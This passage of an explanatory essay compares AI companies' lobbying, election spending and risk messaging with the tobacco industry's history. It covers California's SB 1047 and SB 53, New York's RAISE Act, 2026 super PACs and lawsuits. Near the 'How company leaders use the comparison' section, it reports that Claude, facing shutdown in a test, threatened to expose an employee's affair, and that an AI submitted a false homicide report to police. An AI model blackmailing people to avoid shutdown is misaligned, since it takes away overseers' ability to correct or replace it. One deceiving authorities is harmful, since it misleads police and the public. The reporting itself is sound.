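Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to penalize developers only after a catastrophe, and only if a poor safety plan had contributed to it. Safety groups that had expected Anthropic to welcome the bill were disappointed. After the August amendments, which met some of its requests, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. The company was still a member of TechNet, which opposed the bill.

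Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer, also backed SB 1047, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a statement of support. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, endorsed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested it might end California's technology industry.

One critic listed by the Chamber of Progress in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called SB 1047 "a play for regulatory capture" by large companies. At a town hall, Wiener said big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", as Transformer reported in *Wiener*. In 1954, by contrast, the cigarette makers spoke through one committee and took one position on the science.

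### When the tobacco comparison appeared

While the bill was pending, its best-known defenders used comparisons other than tobacco, or none. Lovely and Lessig both wrote long attacks on the campaign against it in The Nation in August 2024, and neither mentioned tobacco. Marcus compared AI to explosives and to factories that spewed toxic chemicals. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, compared AI to social media in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *California must not fall for tech industry's false choices on AI safety*. Wiener told Semafor, in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, only that "self-regulation doesn't always work". After the veto, Anthony Aguirre (2024), who runs Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, blamed "furious lobbying" by companies that wanted to be "accountable to no one" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*.

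The fullest discussion of tobacco came the next year, from a group that Li helped to lead after Newsom asked her and two other academics to advise the state on AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used cigarettes as a case study in what happens when companies know more about a product's risks than the public does. They stated that they were not suggesting AI companies had the same motives as tobacco companies, and noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks and acknowledged a need for transparency.

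The first federal cigarette warning, in 1966, was a single mild line that tobacco companies had lobbied for. The companies also fought a proposed South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Bommasani and colleagues write that weaker federal regulation overrode the states' efforts. A company that asks Congress to replace state AI laws may want a strong national standard or a weak one, which can be judged by what it wants the federal law to contain.

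Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember, made the comparison more bluntly in November 2025. His RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores said that clause was "designed to basically avoid the problem we had with the tobacco companies", which "knew that cigarettes caused cancer but denied it publicly", as Newsio (2025) reported. He was comparing what companies know about their products more than how they lobby.

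An anonymous, undated article on the website California Compute comes closest to directly comparing the fight over SB 1047 with the fight over tobacco. It describes Newsom's call for more evidence as "a classic delaying mechanism" once used against tobacco regulation. His position does resemble the cigarette makers' "open question" position, since both call for research before rules. But the cigarette companies kept asking for research after their own staff had found the evidence overwhelming. In 2024 scientists openly disagreed about catastrophic AI risk, and Newsom accepted that the state should act on that risk.

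### SB 53 and the chatbot bill

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not make companies liable for the harm their models cause. Only six organizations had objected by August 2025, though Transformer reported continued lobbying and called the bill "watered-down" in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

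The August draft also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Bores dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act too, and the EU AI Act lets developers do their own testing. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case study that disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can distort the evidence it publishes, and that someone independent has to verify its claims.

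In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots, programs that simulate a human relationship, away from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against it and related measures, according to the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, cited in a news report republished by FIPA. TechNet ran advertisements on social media. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

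Newsday reported the industry's argument that the bill was so broad it would take away tutoring programs and other useful tools. Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. A ban that depends on what a chatbot might foreseeably do could well have that effect, so the objection deserved an answer regardless of who paid to spread it.

Child safety is also the issue on which politicians most readily make the tobacco comparison. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described protecting children from chatbots' advice as feeling "like going after 'Big Tobacco' in the 1990s". Like Kendall's testimony about Facebook, that comparison concerns a product and its young users, and it does not depend on the companies' lobbying.

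### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 a new political operation, Leading the Future, announced that donors had committed more than $100 million to elect candidates friendly to AI. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It worked through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. The group attacked the RAISE Act in one advertisement and claimed in another that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, while working at the data company Palantir. A Palantir co-founder was among the group's donors. Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had quit over it. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores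 Is Just the Beginning* (2026) quotes Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the real aim was "to scare other legislators into submission". Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary. The group supported the final RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul had weakened its penalties and reporting rules.

Meta set up its own super PACs, with $65 million for state races, and joined Google in a $10 million committee for California, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First Action, which favors regulation and had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave it $20 million, restricted to public education about AI policy.

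The Campaign Legal Center reported in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups. That total includes Anthropic's donation, so not all of the money went to opposing regulation. Matt Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that by late October a backlash from both parties had pushed the AI super PACs to change tactics.

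Critics of this spending mostly compared it to that of groups other than tobacco companies. The Campaign Legal Center compared it to spending by cryptocurrency, oil and drug companies, and The Nation (2026) to spending by crypto and the pro-Israel group AIPAC. Crypto is the closest match. In 2024 the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into elections, and a major bill it wanted later became law. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, was also Fairshake's spokesman.

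The method is also far more open than the cigarette makers' was. Leading the Future named Bores as its target a year before the election and explained why, and he said he appreciated how straightforward it was. But Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, does not disclose its donors.

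## Whether AI companies hide danger as tobacco companies did

Lobbying and election spending leave public records, but a company that hides a danger tries to leave none. Critics who accuse AI companies of hiding danger disagree about what the danger is. Some think the companies play down the risk that AI could end human life, while others think they emphasize that risk to distract people from the harm AI already does.

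### Two opposite accusations

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Max Tegmark told the Guardian that industry lobbying had distracted governments from existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Six months earlier, 28 countries had signed a declaration in Britain that mentioned "catastrophic harm", GZERO Media reported. Tegmark said the tobacco industry had similarly worked to distract people, delaying regulation until 1980, although the first journal articles linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1955.

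Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that AI executives "shift attention towards potential threats". Cigarette makers, he writes, responded to bad news by asking for more research, and Meta and YouTube still do so when people sue them over addictive design. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. He argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built.

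Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later. He doubts that the executives agreed on a strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the extinction story worked.

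Tegmark had already rejected this theory in Seoul. He found it far-fetched that Sam Altman would try to escape regulation by telling everyone that AI might kill them.

### Tegmark's dates

Both of Tegmark's dates are too late. American and British researchers published major studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and worried cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required warning labels in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1970.

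He was right about the delay, though, and 1980 may even be too early. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) shows that the cigarette companies gained from both early laws. The 1965 law stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising, and its labels gave companies a defense when sick smokers sued. The broadcast ban also ended the free anti-smoking messages that stations had carried to balance the advertisements, which had affected viewers less than the messages did. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products until 2009, 59 years after the 1950 studies.

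### What the companies said and did

The record is mixed on whether Tegmark or Kayser-Bril is right. Tegmark's account implies that AI companies would play down existential risk and fight rules aimed at it, while Kayser-Bril's implies that they would advertise the risk, offer voluntary promises about it and resist binding rules on present harms.

| What happened | Tegmark's charge | Kayser-Bril's charge |
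|---|---|---|
| The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement | Counts against | Supports |
| The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia dismissed or played down the risk | Supports | Counts against |
| Microsoft and OpenAI asked the EU to regulate applications, not models | Supports | Counts against |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 | Supports | Mixed, since they may have wanted voluntary rules |
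| Technology companies fought California's bill on chatbots and minors | No bearing | Supports |
| The EU delayed its high-risk rules but kept the duties on models on schedule | Counts against | Supports |

Company leaders have never agreed in public about the risk of human extinction from AI. Altman was among more than 300 people who signed the May 2023 statement ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). A month later, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, although his chief technology officer had signed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

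The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping Musk would tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. That is close to what Tegmark alleges. But Zuckerberg said much the same in public, so he may simply have thought Musk was wrong.

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. The 2015 statement counts against Kayser-Bril's argument, because Altman then had no AI company to protect and no AI law to escape. The later change fits Tegmark's argument better, unless Altman had changed his mind.

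Kayser-Bril also relies on a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Musk signed it and then started an AI company, which is good evidence that he was inconsistent. But the letter is poor evidence of an industry strategy, because Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute organized it and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it.

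Companies' requests in Brussels fit Kayser-Bril's theory even less well. They asked lawmakers to focus on applications, and rules on applications are the ones that cover biased hiring software and unfair loan decisions. A company trying to draw attention away from those harms would be unlikely to ask for that. The more ordinary explanation is that companies resist most binding rules that would cost them money, whichever danger the rules address.

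### How AI differs from cigarettes

Cigarette makers denied a harm that doctors had already measured in deaths, whereas AI executives warn of harms that mostly have not happened. AI companies can still hide test results, accidents and private estimates of risk. Defenders of the comparison argue that waiting for the deaths was the mistake with tobacco. Kayser-Bril would add that some harms from AI, such as discrimination and deepfakes, are already here.

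Announcing a danger does not prove good faith either, because Philip Morris eventually did it too. Tobacco companies denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive, and according to an internal memo, they "can't defend smoking as 'free choice'" if the smoker was addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes how Philip Morris, after heavy legal losses, conceded to the Senate in October 1997 that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions", and how its leaders came to see advantages in admitting it. In January 1998, several tobacco chiefs acknowledged the health risks under oath for the first time (Nautilus, 2026). Philip Morris also paid for programs to help young people quit, and McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, traced its interest to the threat of regulation. But Philip Morris made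 its admission after decades of denial, while several AI leaders gave their warnings before they had much to sell.

AI also has benefits that cigarettes never had. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hopes AI could fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years. Logan Graham, who runs the company's tests for dangerous abilities, said in the same report that a model able to help make a biological weapon could usually help make vaccines as well. Benefits on this scale are a strong argument against trying to stamp out AI, but a weaker one against the charge that companies hide its dangers. OxyContin relieves severe pain, and its maker still misled doctors about how addictive it was.

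Scientists also disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take the risk very seriously, while Yann LeCun dismisses it. Because the evidence has never been settled, AI companies can't manufacture doubt about it as tobacco companies did about smoking. The strongest reply is that cigarette makers also had real scientists on their side, and that LeCun worked for Meta while he was making his case. That is a reason to ask about his employer, but some scientists would hold his view even if Meta had never hired him.

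In *We've been here before!*, Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us", citing the Grey Hoodie study and the record of the tobacco and oil industries. That history is a good reason for suspicion, but it cannot show what AI executives knew.

In the week of the Seoul summit, Hinton and other researchers published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. A comment in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) predicted that companies would complain that "regulation stifles innovation", and added that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. Companies did make that complaint, but they were not denying the danger when they made it, or when they complained in Brussels about competitiveness.

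### How company leaders use the comparison

Amodei made the comparison himself on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He warned that AI companies that kept quiet about risks could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

Anthropic discloses things that a cigarette maker of the 1960s would have kept secret. It told CBS about a test in which its AI model Claude, facing shutdown at a fictional company, threatened to expose an employee's affair. It also reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. More recently, it told the police that its AI had submitted a false murder report and published an account of it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say Anthropic AI submitted a "false homicide tip"*.

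Still, Anthropic chooses what to publish, and a reputation for candor helps it win customers. Some in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the risks for that reason, and critics have called the company's approach "safety theater". He told CBS that "some of the things just can be verified now", and that the rest would depend on the future. That is a reasonable answer about the blackmail test, which outsiders can repeat, but a weaker one about his prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

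Meta has continued to reject the comparison, as Nick Clegg did in 2021. After the company lost two court cases in March 2026 over harm to young users, its head of communications, Andy Stone, shared a post suggesting that people revisit "what exactly is addictive about cigarettes". According to the post, cigarettes are addictive because of nicotine, whereas people are drawn to social media by other people. QOSHE's *AI's 'Big Tobacco' Moment Is Coming* (2026) also quotes an internal message that jurors in the cases heard: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." That message is about what Meta intended, which Stone's argument about nicotine does not address.

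### Whether the largest companies want regulation

A rival accusation is that the leading AI companies want regulation because it would burden their competitors more. Writers on the left and right made versions of it in September 2026, around the time Amodei called for slower development of powerful models. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, argued that alarm about AI benefits AI companies. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, considered the word "capture" too weak because big business had originated the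 rules.

*Law Proofing the Future* explains how large firms could shape rules in their own favor without acting in bad faith. When the largest firms advise lawmakers, they recommend standards that match what they already do, which rivals with less money or different technology struggle to meet. The article's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which industry groups lobbied to shape. Once it passed, large companies could more easily afford to comply than small ones.

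Amodei has been disputing this accusation since at least 2025, when he argued publicly with Huang. Fortune (2025) reported that he pointed out that Anthropic shares its safety research and was the first company to publish a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety commitments that tighten as models become more capable. A company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to give its research away, but publishing a policy and encouraging everyone to adopt it is also how a company's own practice becomes the industry standard.

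SB 1047 does not fit the accusation well, because it exempted models that cost less to train and most of the largest companies opposed it. But Philip Morris supported FDA regulation of tobacco, so defenders of the AI industry are wrong when they argue that a company that asks for regulation cannot resemble Big Tobacco.

Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. It had been preparing for such a law for more than a decade, even while the industry was fighting the agency in court. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes a 1999 internal presentation in which the company called it "desirable to work with regulators". In a 1998 legal paper, the company described "reasonable" regulation under which adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking and the government would keep them informed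 of those risks. Glantz and colleagues read this as a plan to shift liability and responsibility away from the manufacturer.

The law did much for public health by requiring large graphic warnings, banning many flavorings and letting states restrict cigarette marketing again. But it also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine, and it did not ban menthol. Products on sale by February 2007 did not need the agency's approval, while most later ones did. This suited the market leader, and Glantz and colleagues argue that almost any law that preserved the status quo would have suited it too. Manufacturers and growers also received three nonvoting seats on the committee that advises the agency on science.

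When Massachusetts tried to make companies disclose cigarette ingredients, Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to create the appearance of broad local opposition, as *Hiding in the Shadows* describes. One can therefore learn little from an AI company's endorsement of a bill without knowing which clauses the company asked for and what its trade associations were doing at the time. TechNet, one of Anthropic's trade associations, opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic cautiously supported it.

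### What would prove concealment

In May 2009 an appeals court upheld Judge Kessler's ruling against the tobacco companies because they had known their statements were false and meant to deceive. The judges distinguished this from "accidental falsehoods or sincere attempts to persuade". A case against an AI company that met this strict standard would need to show what its staff had found, which executives knew, and what the company told the public or lawmakers instead. A leaked email in which an executive worries about extinction would prove very little if the executive had already expressed the same worry publicly.

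Evidence of this kind came out of the tobacco industry through insiders and courts. Jeffrey Wigand, who had been Brown & Williamson's chief scientist, began by helping a *60 Minutes* producer interpret secret Philip Morris papers from an anonymous sender. He later agreed to speak on the program about what his own company knew, according to *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems* (2025). Legal settlements then opened an estimated 40 million pages, a figure from *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Researchers had based almost 800 publications on these papers by the time of the review *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*

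Employees at AI companies have had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which Altman said embarrassed him, according to Dazed magazine. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed that account and, CBS News reported, said their dismissal would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns. Secrecy agreements and dismissals make it easier to hide dangers, but they are not evidence that OpenAI was hiding a particular one.

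### The 2026 lawsuits

Court cases may provide better evidence. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. By then, more than 20 other suits were pending against OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had settled. Courts had also refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, which protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

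These were setbacks for the companies, but none was a finding that an AI company had hidden what it knew. A complaint contains only allegations, a company can settle without admitting anything, and the Section 230 rulings decided only that the companies could not use that defense.

The cases also concern products, so a jury's finding that a chatbot contributed to a teenager's death would not show that its maker lobbied dishonestly against SB 1047. ASH, the British anti-smoking charity, draws a similar distinction about social media between the Danish politician Mette Frederiksen, who used the tobacco comparison to talk about children's exposure, and the British politician Wes Streeting, who used it to talk about company tactics. A lawsuit would connect product harm to company tactics if it produced documents showing that a company knew of a danger while it assured legislators there was none.

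A private settlement can end a case before such papers come out in court, so the public may never see them. The 1998 tobacco settlements, however, required the companies to publish their files.
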